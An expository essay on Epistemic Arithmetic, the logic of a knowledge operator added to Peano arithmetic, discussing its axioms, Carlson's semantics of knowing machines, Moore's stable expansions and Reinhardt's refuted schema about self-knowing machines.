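# What knowledge and provability operators mean in formal models of machines that reason about themselves

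## What is a knowledge operator, and what would a semantics for it supply?

Epistemic logic studies reasoning about knowledge. One branch concerns idealised agents, usually machines, that know arithmetic and can also reason about what they know. To describe such an agent, logicians add a knowledge operator K to the formal language of arithmetic. K turns a sentence φ into the sentence Kφ, which means "the agent knows that φ". In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander (2013) gives the simple example K(1+1=2), which reads "I (the agent) know 1+1=2". A provability operator, □, likewise turns φ into □φ, which means "φ is provable in a given formal theory".

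Interest in these languages comes largely from an argument about minds and machines. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that formal systems of arithmetic leave some arithmetical truths unproved, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued from this that no machine can match the human mind. Such arguments depend on what a reasoner can know about its own reliability. One can use K to write claims about this as formulas and work out what follows from them.

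Logicians largely agree on a short list of axioms for the knowledge operator K, but these axioms don't specify what would make a sentence Kφ true. A semantics for K would specify this, and the standard theory doesn't include one.

### Arithmetic, code numbers and the diagonal lemma

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiomatic theory of the natural numbers. Its language has a name for zero, a symbol S for the successor (the next number), and symbols for addition and multiplication; the numeral for 2 is S(S(0)). Two axioms state that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. Four equations define addition and multiplication: x+0 = x, x+S(y) = S(x+y), x·0 = 0 and x·S(y) = x·y+x. The induction axioms state that, for each formula φ(x), if φ holds of 0, and holds of S(x) whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. When Alexander (2013),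 in *A machine that knows its own code*, adds K to this language, he lets induction apply to formulas containing K, so that one can use induction to prove facts about what the agent knows.

PA is a theory of numbers, but it can treat sentences indirectly, through code numbers. Any systematic numbering works. For example, if the symbol 0 gets the number 1 and the symbol = gets 3, the sentence 0=0 can have the code 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270, and factorising 270 recovers the sentence. The code of φ is written ⌜φ⌝. Operations on sentences, such as negating one or substituting a numeral for a variable, become calculations on numbers, which PA can carry out.

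Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computer programs, also have code numbers, and W_e is the set of numbers that the machine with code number e eventually lists. A machine can run through all proofs in PA and list the code of each theorem, so the codes of PA's theorems form one of the sets W_e. No machine lists the set of all x that do not belong to W_x, because if that set were W_e for some e, then e would belong to it exactly when e did not. The formula "x ∈ W_e" abbreviates a formula of ordinary arithmetic.

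The diagonal lemma brings self-reference into this setting. For every formula ψ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence σ such that PA proves σ ↔ ψ(⌜σ⌝). To prove this, let d(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by taking the formula with code n and replacing its free variable with the numeral for n. Let m be the code of the formula ψ(d(x)), and let σ be the sentence ψ(d(m)), with the numeral for m in place of x. By the definition of d, d(m) is the code of σ. PA proves this equality, so it also proves σ ↔ ψ(⌜σ⌝).

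The best-known use of this idea is Gödel's. Let ψ(x) be "x is not the code of a theorem of PA". The lemma gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to the statement that G is not a theorem of PA. If PA proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and so would prove the negation of G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

### Operator or predicate

Like the negation sign, K attaches to a formula and yields a longer formula. Another way to express knowledge is to use a predicate, Know(x), that applies to numbers. Know(⌜1+1=2⌝) then means "the agent knows the sentence with this code".

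The predicate is more expressive than the operator. With the predicate, one can say in a single sentence that the agent knows something PA does not prove, by stating that some x has the property Know and is not the code of a theorem. With the operator, one can only write Kφ for one φ at a time, so general laws have to be schemas, with an instance for each φ. But the diagonal lemma applies to Know(x), as it does to any formula with a free variable, and gives a sentence that is equivalent to the claim that it is not known. This leads to a contradiction under the usual principles of knowledge, which is why Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, treats K as an operator. The operator blocks this derivation because Kφ contains the formula φ itself, rather than a code number that a variable could replace.

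A knowledge operator K can apply to formulas with free variables, so ∀x(φ(x) → Kφ(x)) is well formed. It means that whenever a number has the property φ, the agent knows that it does, with the number given as a numeral. Knowing that the smallest counterexample to some conjecture is odd, without knowing which number it is, would not count.

### The axioms of Epistemic Arithmetic

Epistemic Arithmetic (EA) is Peano arithmetic plus four principles for K:

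- K∀xφ → ∀xKφ. If the agent knows that all numbers satisfy φ, then of each number it knows that it satisfies φ.
- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). An agent that knows a conditional and also knows its first half knows the second half.
- Kφ → φ. Whatever the agent knows is true. The usual name is factivity, though Aldini, Fano and Graziani, in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, call it infallibilism.
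- Kφ → KKφ. An agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ. This is the principle of introspection.

The last three are the characteristic principles of S4, one of the standard systems of modal logic (the logic of operators such as "necessarily").

The quantifier principle is nearly harmless, but it presupposes that the agent knows, of each number, that it exists. William Reinhardt, one of the theory's founders, was more careful. In *The Consistency of a Variant of Church's Thesis with an Axiomatic Theory* (Reinhardt 1985), the axiom yields only that the agent knows, of each x, "if x exists, then φ". Induction then removes the condition. The agent knows that 0 exists, and if it knows that x exists, it knows that S(x) does, so it knows this of every number. Reinhardt wrote the operator as B, for the German *beweisbar* ("provable"), while this text uses K.

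The converse, ∀xKφ → K∀xφ, known as the Barcan formula, is deliberately omitted. For example, an agent might know exactly the theorems of PA. For each number n, PA proves that n is not the code of a PA-proof of 0=1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA (if consistent) does not prove the general statement that no number is such a code. This agent would know every instance but not the generalisation.

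In EA, the agent also knows all of this. In Koellner's formulation, Σ is the list of the axioms of PA and the principles of knowledge, and the axioms of EA are everything in Σ together with Kφ for every φ in Σ. So K(Kφ → φ) is an axiom too, which means the agent knows that its own knowledge is factive. It follows that the agent knows everything EA proves, in the sense that whenever EA proves a sentence σ, it also proves Kσ. If σ is in Σ, Kσ is an axiom. If σ is an axiom that already begins with K, introspection gives Kσ. If σ was inferred from τ and τ → σ, with Kτ and K(τ → σ) already proved, the second principle on the list gives Kσ. Reinhardt also derives x+y = z → K(x+y = z), so the agent knows every correct addition.

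No actual person or computer has knowledge that is closed under logic. Such an agent would know every logical truth, and Koellner observes that most of these have more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. He accepts the idealisation for the sake of argument, because he is responding to people who think they can prove that the human mind surpasses every machine, and he wants to grant them as strong a notion of knowledge as they could ask for.

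### Three readings of K

Three logicians did most to shape the theory, and each read K in a different way.

Stewart Shapiro read K as "ideally, or potentially, knowable". *In Defense of Epistemic Arithmetic* (Horsten, 1998) describes his purpose as bringing classical and intuitionistic arithmetic into a single system, Epistemic Arithmetic (EA). Intuitionists hold that to prove a number with some property exists, one must be able to produce it, while classical mathematicians also accept indirect proofs. EA can express both kinds of existence claim. ∃xφ is the classical one, and ∃xKφ approximates the constructive one, that there is a number which can be shown to satisfy φ. EA can also combine them, as in ∃xKφ(x) → ∃yψ(y), which states that if one can find an x with property φ, then there is a y with property ψ, though perhaps nobody can find it. Neither classical nor intuitionistic arithmetic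 can express this alone. Shapiro gave a translation of intuitionistic sentences into EA, and Nicolas Goodman proved in 1984 that an intuitionistic sentence is provable in intuitionistic arithmetic exactly when its translation is provable in EA.

Reinhardt, who was concerned with disputes about Gödel's theorems, read K as "it is intuitively provable that". On his reading, ¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬φ expresses that φ is absolutely undecidable, meaning that neither φ nor its negation can be proved by any means, rather than just in a particular system. He wanted to test versions of Church's Thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever can be calculated by a definite method. In his version, if every number with a property φ can be proved to have it, then some machine lists exactly the numbers with that property. In symbols, this is ∀x(φ → Kφ) → ∃e∀x(φ ↔ x ∈ W_e).

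Timothy Carlson read the knowledge operator as "can eventually come to be known". He used Reinhardt's theory to settle a conjecture Reinhardt had left open, that an agent of this kind can consistently know that it is a machine as long as it does not know which machine it is. His 2000 paper, *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*, defines knowing entities and knowing machines precisely and then proves the conjecture.

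All three readings concern what the agent could come to know or prove, not what it has in mind at a given moment. This makes introspection easier to accept, because someone who has proved φ can inspect the proof and so establish that φ is provable, whereas philosophers dispute whether people who know something always know that they know it. The readings are still imprecise. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, asks whether a sentence must be provable by a fixed person, the community of mathematicians, or humanity. He thinks the choice matters little as long as the agent is not superhuman. Provability in a given formal system has an exact analysis in terms of Turing machines, but Koellner sees little hope of anything comparable for absolute provability, and finds little agreement even on the principles that govern it.

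### What a semantics does

In a model-theoretic semantics, a structure determines whether each sentence is true. A structure consists of a domain of objects and an interpretation of every symbol. For arithmetic, the intended structure has the natural numbers as its domain and ordinary addition and multiplication as its operations. The semantics defines truth for equations first, then for sentences built from them. An equation is true if both sides have the same value, ¬φ is true if φ is not, and ∀xφ is true if φ holds of every number.

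This list also needs a clause that states when Kφ is true. The truth value of φ is not enough to determine this, because two arithmetical sentences may both be true while the agent knows only one of them. A structure for the extended language must therefore contain something more, such as a set of possible situations or a set of proofs, that determines whether Kφ holds.

A semantics can also be used to prove consistency. If every axiom is true in some structure, no contradiction follows from them, because valid inference preserves truth and a contradiction is false in every structure. Reinhardt used a closely related method, an interpretation he credits to M. H. Löb. He translated Kφ as "φ, and φ is provable in PA with a truth predicate added". He then showed that every theorem of PA with the operator translates into a theorem of plain PA, so the larger theory is consistent if PA is. His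 version of Church's Thesis is also true under this translation.

Löb's reading is not what Reinhardt meant by K. It ties the agent's knowledge to one fixed formal system, and Reinhardt wanted to investigate whether intuitive provability is confined to any such system. An interpretation can therefore prove the axioms consistent without settling whether they suit the notion they were written for. To settle that, one needs to check whether each axiom is true under an interpretation faithful to that notion.

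Horsten (1994) tried something of this kind in *Modal-Epistemic Variants of Shapiro's System of Epistemic Arithmetic*. Horsten's later account splits Shapiro's K into two parts, "it is possible that" and "some mathematician has a proof that". Factivity then no longer holds by logic alone. The possibility of a proof of φ implies only that φ is possibly true, and inferring φ from this requires the further premise that arithmetical truths could not have been otherwise. The inference can fail for sentences about what mathematicians have actually proved. For example, someone might have proved that somebody has a proof of 5+7 = 12 even if in fact nobody has proved it.

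A system of axioms and rules is sound for a class of structures if every sentence it proves is true in all structures of the class, and complete if it proves every sentence that is true in all of them. If a system is sound, one can show that a sentence is unprovable by finding a single structure in the class where it is false. The word "complete" has a different meaning when applied to PA. Gödel showed that PA is incomplete in the sense that some arithmetical sentences can be neither proved nor refuted in it, which is compatible with the completeness of the underlying logic.

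### Axioms without truth conditions

Most users of Epistemic Arithmetic treat formulas of the form Kφ as atoms. Logic treats K(1+1=2) as an unanalysed unit, and the truth of 1+1=2 plays no part in deciding whether that unit is true. Only the axioms link one such formula to another, or to the sentence inside it.

Horsten called the lack of an illuminating and precise semantics the weakest aspect of Epistemic Arithmetic. He compared it to modal logic in the 1950s, when there were many systems but no common account of what they were about, and critics, especially W. V. Quine, suspected that nobody knew what the symbols meant. He did not think a theory must wait for a formal semantics, though. Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory were a good formalisation decades before anyone had defined a structure mathematically. But the axioms already had a fairly definite informal meaning, and the informal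 meaning of "intuitively provable" is less definite than that of "set".

Aldini and colleagues prove their own results from the EA axioms. In other work on the theory, they concede that the missing semantics is a weakness, but they say they omit it deliberately because predicates of knowledge lead to contradictions. This is a good reason to keep Know(x) out of the agent's language but a weaker reason to omit truth conditions, because a clause for K belongs to the description of the structures and does not require a knowledge predicate in the language.

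Their defence of the theorems is stronger. They argue that their own results, and those of Reinhardt and Carlson, come from formal deduction, which does not depend on what K means. They allow one exception, Alexander's construction of a machine that knows its own code, which appeals to Church's Thesis. They are right about a contradiction derived from the axioms, because anyone who accepts the axioms for some notion of knowledge has to accept the result for that notion. But the derivation does not help someone decide whether the axioms hold of intuitive provability, and since Kφ is treated as an atom, that person has only the informal reading to consult.

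## What do the axioms leave open, and how far do Carlson's structures close the gap?

The axioms of Epistemic Arithmetic (EA) are all true if Kφ just means φ, a reading that has nothing to do with knowledge. Factivity and introspection both become φ → φ. The principle that knowledge carries over conditionals becomes (φ → ψ) → (φ → ψ), and the quantifier principle becomes ∀xφ → ∀xφ. Axioms that begin with K, such as K(Kφ → φ), also become logical truths or axioms of PA.

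This reading makes the agent omniscient, because φ → Kφ also becomes φ → φ. Nobody who works with EA intends an omniscient agent, but the axioms do not rule one out. They do not refute the Barcan formula either, since it is trivially true under this reading.

### Erasing K from a proof

The same idea shows how much arithmetic the agent knows. Suppose EA proves a sentence σ of arithmetic that contains no K. Deleting every K from the proof turns each axiom into a logical truth or an axiom of PA, and each inference from τ and τ → ρ to ρ is still correct. Since σ is unchanged, the result is a proof of σ in PA. EA therefore proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA, and it is consistent if PA is. Halbach and Horsten (2000) call this the "eraser" translation in *Two Proof-Theoretic Remarks on EA + ECT*.

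EA does not prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove this, and deleting K turns any EA-proof into a PA-proof. The agent knows the axioms of PA and knows that whatever it knows is true, but to conclude that PA is consistent it would also need the step from "PA proves φ" to Kφ. EA cannot prove this conditional for every φ, because deleting K would then give a PA-proof of "if PA proves φ, then φ", which for φ = (0=1) is the statement that PA is consistent.

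The eraser also helps to show that the axioms leave open whether the agent can settle Gödel's sentence G, which is true exactly if PA does not prove it. KG ∨ K¬G means that the agent can settle G. This is true on the omniscient reading, so EA does not refute it. EA does not prove it either. Shapiro proved, as Halbach and Horsten report, that EA proves a disjunction Kφ ∨ Kψ only if it proves Kφ or proves Kψ. If EA proved KG or K¬G, it would also prove G or prove ¬G, by factivity. By the eraser, PA would then prove the same sentence, but PA proves neither (assuming its theorems are true).

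Erasure stops working when the theory includes a claim about machines. Halbach and Horsten study a version of Church's Thesis in EA: if the agent knows that for every x there is a y for which it knows φ(x,y), then some Turing machine calculates such a y from each x. Without the K's, this becomes the false claim that whenever every x has a y for which φ(x,y) holds, some Turing machine calculates such a y from each x. For a counterexample, let y be 1 if x belongs to W_x and 0 if it does not. A machine that calculated y from x could be used to list the numbers x that do not belong to W_x, which no machine can do.

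Halbach and Horsten therefore replace Kφ by "EA proves φ, and φ". With this translation they show that every arithmetical sentence EA can derive from instances of the thesis is provable in PA plus the schema "if PA proves φ, then φ". They leave open whether PA alone is enough, and whether the result still holds if one adds the thesis as an axiom, so that the agent knows it too.

### Readings that some axioms exclude

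Another reading starts from a list of sentences and counts Kφ as true if φ is on the list. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, identifies a machine with the list of everything it knows in the language of PA extended with K, and gives three simple examples. The know-nothing machine lists no sentences. The all-knowing machine lists every sentence, including the false ones, so it differs from the omniscient agent above. The third machine lists exactly the consequences of PA.

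| Reading of K | K(φ→ψ) → (Kφ→Kψ) | Kφ → φ | Kφ → KKφ | K of each PA axiom | K(Kφ → φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kφ means φ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Know-nothing machine | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| All-knowing machine | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Consequences of PA | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The know-nothing machine satisfies both factivity and introspection because its list is empty. Only the axioms that require the agent to know something exclude it. Factivity excludes the all-knowing machine, which lists every statement, including 0≠0.

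The PA machine comes closest to being a real knower. Everything on its list is true, and the list is closed under logic. But PA has no axioms about K, so K(1+1=2) does not follow from PA. The machine knows that 1+1=2 without knowing that it knows this. It also does not know that whatever it knows is true, because K(0=1) → 0=1 does not follow from PA.

The axioms of EA allow an omniscient agent. Adding the assumption that the agent is a machine rules this out, because no machine can list every arithmetical truth.

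These odd readings are useful in proofs. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander 2012) describes an arithmetician who knows PA and also knows that it does not know Ψ, a true sentence that PA does not prove. To show that this description is consistent, Alexander needs to show that Ψ does not follow from what the arithmetician knows, including ¬KΨ. He takes a structure in which the axioms of PA are true and Ψ is false, and reads K there as plain truth. This makes ¬KΨ true, along with everything else the arithmetician knows, while Ψ is false, so Ψ does not follow. The all-knowing reading would not have worked here, because it makes KΨ true.

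K can mean truth only because it is an operator. The truth of Kφ depends on the shorter formula φ, so we can define truth for all formulas in order of length. If a predicate Know(x) meant truth, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true.

### Carlson's base logic

The readings so far are separate examples, but Carlson gave a general definition of a structure for languages with K in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. Alexander restates it for a single operator. The definition, known as the base logic, treats each formula Kφ as much like an atom as possible.

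An assignment gives every variable a value in the domain. One needs assignments because a formula like x=0 has no truth value until x has a value. A base-logic structure consists of an ordinary structure for arithmetic together with a function that gives True or False for each formula Kφ and each assignment. The truth of all other formulas is then defined in the usual way. The function must satisfy three constraints:

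- If x is not free in φ, the value of x makes no difference to Kφ.
- Renaming bound variables makes no difference. K∀x(x=x) and K∀y(y=y) have the same truth value.
- If one replaces x by another variable y in Kφ, the resulting formula has the truth value that Kφ has when x takes the value of y. (This assumes that no quantifier in φ captures the new y.)

The third constraint, called weak substitution, covers only variables, because a variable contributes only its value. Other terms can describe the same object in different ways. Suppose the language has a name c for the number of planets, which is 8. The agent knows of the number 8 that it equals 8, so K(x=8) is true when x has the value 8. If any term could replace x, K(c=8) would follow, and the agent would know the number of planets by logic alone. In EA, the difference disappears for arithmetical terms. PA proves 2+2=4, so the agent knows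 it and can move between the two descriptions. But the base logic also has to cover agents that know much less.

Under this restriction, ∀xKφ(x) → Kφ(y) is true in every base-logic structure, but ∀xKφ(x) → Kφ(S(S(0))) can fail. This is because the three constraints don't connect what the agent knows about the number 2 with what it knows about the numeral S(S(0)).

Alexander's 2011 paper uses an even weaker logic, which treats each formula Kφ as a separate sentence symbol with no internal structure. Substituting z for x in K(x=y) leaves it unchanged, because the symbol contains no variable to replace. This is ordinary first-order logic, but a quantifier in front of K has no effect. In Carlson's version, ∀xKφ(x) means that the agent knows φ of every object in the domain.

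Alexander obtains completeness and compactness with little extra work by interpreting the base logic in first-order logic. The interpretation replaces Kφ, where φ has the free variables x and y, with an atomic formula P(x,y), using a different predicate symbol P for each pattern of formula. The three constraints ensure that this replacement is consistent. Because first-order logic is complete, a machine can list all the formulas that are true in every base-logic structure, and all the consequences of any theory it can list. Compactness means that if φ follows from a theory, it follows from finitely many of its sentences.

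The base logic hardly constrains what K means as a knowledge operator. A base-logic structure can make K(1+1=2 ∧ 0=0) true and K(1+1=2) false. None of the four principles of EA holds in every such structure, so all four have to be added as axioms.

### Knowing as following from a theory

The second part of the semantics assigns an intended structure, N_T, to each set T of sentences in the language of EA. N_T has the natural numbers as its domain and interprets the arithmetical symbols in the usual way. Kφ is true in N_T under an assignment exactly if T entails the sentence obtained from φ by replacing each free variable with the numeral for its value. For example, if x has the value 0 and y the value 2, then K∀z(x = y+z) is true exactly if T entails ∀z(0 = S(S(0))+z).

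This definition is not circular. "T entails φ" means that φ is true in every base-logic structure in which all the sentences of T are true. These structures may interpret K almost arbitrarily, so what T entails does not depend on N_T.

N_T is a structure of the required kind for three reasons. A variable that is not free in φ is never replaced by a numeral, so its value does not matter. Formulas that differ only in their bound variables entail each other. Replacing x by y and then inserting the numeral for y's value gives the same sentence as inserting that numeral for x.

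Alexander calls a theory true if it is true in its own intended structure. A consistent theory need not be true in this sense. For example, the theory whose only axiom is ¬K(0=0) is consistent, because a base-logic structure can make every Kφ false. But every theory entails 0=0, so K(0=0) is true in this theory's intended structure, and its axiom is false there.

Carlson calls a theory T a knowing entity if N_T satisfies the axioms of knowledge, and a knowing machine is a knowing entity that a Turing machine can list. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, compares such an agent to an intelligent system left in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems. The agent knows every theorem on the list, however long each takes to appear.

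### Checking the axioms

The principle K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) holds in N_T for every T. Suppose K(φ → ψ) and Kφ are true in N_T under some assignment. Then T entails φ → ψ and φ, with each free variable replaced by the numeral for its assigned value. So T entails ψ with the same replacements, which makes Kψ true under that assignment.

N_T also satisfies induction for every T, including for formulas that contain K. If a formula is true of 0 in N_T, and true of m+1 whenever it is true of m, then it is true of every number, because the domain contains only the ordinary natural numbers. This doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so it holds even if T contains no arithmetic.

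Introspection requires more of T. In Alexander's proof, T must contain every instance of the principle just checked, and Kφ for every φ true in all base-logic structures. T must also be closed under K, meaning that if σ is in T, so is Kσ. Suppose Kφ is true in N_T, and for simplicity let φ have no free variables.

1. By the definition of N_T, T entails φ.
2. By compactness, φ follows from finitely many sentences σ₁, …, σₙ of T. So σ₁ → (… → (σₙ → φ)) is true in every base-logic structure.
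3. T therefore contains K(σ₁ → (… → (σₙ → φ))).
4. Using the principle for conditionals n times, T entails Kσ₁ → (… → (Kσₙ → Kφ)).
5. Since T is closed under K, it contains Kσ₁, …, Kσₙ, and so it entails Kφ.
6. By the definition of N_T again, KKφ is true.

The PA machine fails at step 3 because PA contains no sentences about K. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) deliberately takes no side in the dispute over introspection and instead asks which other axioms a theory needs for introspection to be true in its intended structure.

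The agent's knowledge of logic can also require extra axioms. The formula ∀xKφ(x) → Kφ(y) is true in every base-logic structure, so the agent should know it of every number. By the definition of N_T, this requires T to entail the version with a numeral in place of y, which is not a logical truth. Alexander therefore adds as axioms all the sentences that result from inserting numerals into logically valid formulas, a schema he calls assigned validity. EA with the strong mechanistic thesis doesn't need this schema, because it already entails these sentences.

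Alexander's 2020 paper also separates the axioms that depend on the choice of theory from those that do not. It calls a set of axioms generic if they remain true in the intended structure for every extension of the theory that is closed under K and that a machine can list. The principle for conditionals and the axioms of PA are generic. So is the statement that the agent is a machine, since a machine can list the numbers n for which a listable theory entails φ(n). Introspection is generic only together with the axioms used in the proof above.

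### Why factivity is harder

Factivity is not generic, because one can extend a theory with false sentences. It holds in N_T exactly if T is true there. If T is true in N_T, so is everything T entails, so everything the agent knows is true. Conversely, if factivity holds, every sentence of T is true in N_T, because T entails it and the agent therefore knows it.

This creates a difficulty when factivity is an axiom of T. Showing that Kφ → φ is true in N_T requires showing that all of T is true in N_T, and T includes Kφ → φ.

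For a simple theory, we can avoid this problem. Alexander's 2011 paper gives a shortened version of Carlson's simplification of an argument by Shapiro. Let Σ consist of PA, factivity, and axioms stating that the agent knows logic, arithmetic and the principle for conditionals. We define a new structure over the natural numbers in which Kφ is true exactly if φ is true in that structure and Σ entails φ. Again, we can determine which formulas are true in order of length. Factivity is now true by definition, and the other axioms are easy to check. For instance, if φ is an axiom of PA, it is true of the natural numbers and Σ entails it, so Kφ is true.

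All of Σ is therefore true in this structure, and so is everything Σ entails. This makes the requirement that φ be true redundant, so Kφ is true exactly if Σ entails φ. This is therefore the intended structure of Σ. The agent also knows its own factivity, since Σ entails each sentence Kφ → φ.

The shortcut does not carry over directly to a theory that includes the statement that the agent is a machine. To verify this statement in the new structure, we would need a machine that lists the numbers for which φ is both provable and true. A machine can list the numbers for which φ is provable, but we cannot drop "and true" until we show that the whole theory is true. Carlson nevertheless proved that EA is a knowing machine, and that it remains one when the strong mechanistic thesis is added. According to Alexander, nearly all the difficulty of the second proof lies in factivity.

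### What kind of meaning this gives K

Epistemic Arithmetic has a formal semantics, so the complaint that it lacks one needs to be more specific. The base logic does not answer the complaint, since it allows almost any interpretation of K, but the intended structures do provide truth conditions. One can use them to explain why the PA machine fails introspection, or why a consistent theory can be wrong about its own knowledge. However, whether Kφ is true in these structures depends on what T entails, and T is the list of axioms whose meaning was in question.

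"T entails φ" is the right condition for Kφ when the knower is a machine, because the machine's knowledge is the list of sentences that follow from its theory. Alexander's 2020 paper goes further and drops the vocabulary of knowledge, because "the added intuition would not be worth the philosophical distraction". It replaces the "agent i knows φ" of earlier work with "theory i entails φ". This doesn't change the mathematics, which suggests that these structures were already a semantics of entailment.

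Reinhardt and Shapiro had a different interpretation of EA in mind, which Horsten describes as the natural numbers together with K understood as absolute provability, that is, provability by any means. In Alexander's "intended structure" of EA, by contrast, the only arithmetical statements the agent knows are the theorems of PA. This follows from the erasure argument, and it means the agent does not know that PA is consistent. Yet people who accept the axioms of PA as true can easily argue informally that PA is consistent: the axioms are true, the rules of inference preserve truth, and 0=1 is false. On Reinhardt's reading of K, PA's consistency should therefore count as provable.

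Adding the consistency of PA to the theory, along with K of it, makes the agent know that PA is consistent, but only by stipulation. Gödel's first theorem still applies to the new theory, so there are other true arithmetical sentences the agent does not know. No listable theory avoids this, and choosing one as the standard for K would tie the agent's knowledge to a single formal system, as Löb's reading did. Carlson's knowing entities need not be listable, so his definition does not require such a choice, but it also gives no way to determine which entity corresponds to absolute provability.

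Horsten proposes a test for formalisations. When people disagree about a principle, a good formalisation should make clear why the principle is true. If its semantics does not, there is reason to suspect that the formalisation goes beyond the core meaning of the notion. The intended structures explain the principle for conditionals well, since it holds because entailment is closed under logic. They explain introspection less well. Introspection holds for theories closed under K, and EA is closed under K because its founders stipulated that the agent knows the axioms. This gives someone who doubts that provers can always prove that they have proved something no new reason to accept it.

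### Moore's stable expansions

The computer scientist Robert Moore reached a similar clause for self-knowledge through autoepistemic logic, which he introduced in 1985 to describe an ideal agent reasoning about what it does and does not believe. In one of his examples, a man concludes that he has no older brother because he would know if he had one. Moore's operator stands for belief, and beliefs can be false, but K can replace it here.

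A stable expansion of an agent's premises A is a set T containing exactly the sentences that follow from A combined with Kφ for every φ in T and ¬Kφ for every φ not in T. Each Kφ is treated as an atom when working out what follows. Kφ is true exactly if φ belongs to T, much as in Carlson's structures. But the definition of T refers to T itself, so one cannot calculate T from A step by step. One has to propose a candidate and check whether it satisfies the definition.

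Some sets of premises have more than one stable expansion, and others have none. The premise Kp → p has two. In one, p is not in T, so ¬Kp is available and p does not follow. In the other, p is in T, so Kp is available, and p follows from it and the premise. Here the agent believes p only because it believes p. The premise ¬Kp → p has no stable expansion. If p is not in T, ¬Kp is available, and p follows from it and the premise. If p is in T, ¬Kp is not available and nothing supports p.

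Carlson's structures do not have these problems. For each T there is exactly one N_T, because what T entails is settled before K is interpreted. The premise Kp → p does not entail p, so an agent with just that premise does not know p. Self-reference arises only when one asks whether T is true in N_T.

The two accounts also differ about ignorance. Moore's agent believes ¬Kφ for every φ it does not believe, and no machine can do this for arithmetic. Suppose a machine listed a consistent stable expansion T that included PA. For every φ, either φ or ¬Kφ would appear on the list, but never both, because Kφ is in T whenever φ is. We could then decide whether φ was in T by waiting to see which one appeared. But by a strengthened form of Gödel's first theorem, no method decides membership in a consistent theory that includes PA and is closed under logic. A knowing machine is possible because it need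 not be aware of everything it does not know. If T is now the theory of such a machine, there is some φ for which T entails neither φ nor ¬Kφ, although ¬Kφ is true in N_T.

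## Which theorems about self-knowing machines depend on an interpretation?

Some results about self-knowing machines are contradictions derived from the axioms of Epistemic Arithmetic (EA). They hold for every operator that obeys the axioms, whatever it means. Other results show that a thesis is consistent with the axioms, which requires at least one structure in which the thesis and the axioms are true together. Logicians also restate the theorems in ordinary language, as in "I know that I am a machine, but not which one". These restatements need a reading of K that someone has defended.

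### Refuting Reinhardt's schema

An agent that knew its own code could use it to work out codes for parts of its knowledge. In Alexander's example, the agent computes the code of a machine that lists exactly the numbers x for which it knows that machine x runs forever. Under Reinhardt's schema, ∃eK∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e), for every φ with one free variable there is a number e that the agent knows to be the code of a machine listing exactly the x for which it knows φ. Reinhardt refuted the schema by finding a φ for which it contradicts EA.

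One such formula is φ(x) = "x ∉ W_x". The derivation below expands the one in slides by Aldini.

1. K∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e), for some e. This is the schema.
2. K(Kφ(e) ↔ e ∈ W_e). By the quantifier principle, the agent knows the biconditional of each number x, and e is one of these numbers.
3. K(Kφ(e) ↔ ¬φ(e)). Since φ(e) is the sentence e ∉ W_e, e ∈ W_e is equivalent to ¬φ(e).
4. K(Kφ(e) → φ(e)). This is the axiom that the agent knows its own factivity.
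5. K(φ(e) ∧ ¬Kφ(e)). If φ(e) were false, the biconditional in line 3 would give Kφ(e), and the conditional in line 4 would then give φ(e). So φ(e) is true, and by the biconditional Kφ(e) is false. The agent knows both premises, so it knows this conclusion.
6. Kφ(e) and K¬Kφ(e). The agent knows both halves of line 5.
7. ¬Kφ(e). This follows from K¬Kφ(e) by factivity, and it contradicts Kφ(e).

Only line 4 uses the agent's knowledge of its own factivity. The proof also needs factivity itself, which line 7 uses. The all-knowing machine satisfies lines 1 to 6 without contradiction because some of what it "knows" is false. No line uses introspection, so someone who rejects Kφ → KKφ still has to accept the result.

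In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander points out that Reinhardt left the assumption in line 4 implicit, as part of a general requirement that the agent know the axioms. He isolates it in a shorter proof about a fixed number e. Suppose the agent knows Kψ ↔ ⌜ψ⌝ ∈ W_e for every sentence ψ. The diagonal lemma applies to the arithmetical formula "y ∈ W_e", though not to the operator K, and gives a sentence φ that PA proves equivalent to ⌜φ⌝ ∉ W_e. This makes Kφ equivalent to ¬φ, and factivity then yields φ, as in line 5. The agent knows every premise of this argument, including factivity, so it knows φ. But then ⌜φ⌝ is in W_e, which makes φ false.

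Treating K as an operator keeps self-reference out of the agent's language only if no arithmetical formula is equivalent to K. When an agent knows its own code, such a formula exists.

### A truth the agent cannot know

Without the outer K, the schema becomes ∃e∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e), meaning that a machine can list the numbers x for which the agent knows φ, whether or not the agent knows this. This schema is consistent, but it implies that the agent's knowledge has a gap.

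Let φ(x) be "x ∉ W_x" again. For some e, Kφ(e) is equivalent to e ∈ W_e, and so to ¬φ(e). By factivity, Kφ(e) also implies φ(e), so Kφ(e) is false. Therefore φ(e) is true, but the agent does not know it. It does not know ¬φ(e) either, because ¬φ(e) is false. In Reinhardt's terms, φ(e) is absolutely undecidable.

Carlson's structures give an example. Let T be the theory of a knowing machine, and let machine e list the numbers x for which T entails that machine x never lists its own code. If T entailed that machine e never lists its own code, then machine e would list it, and T would entail a falsehood. So machine e never lists its own code, but T does not entail this fact.

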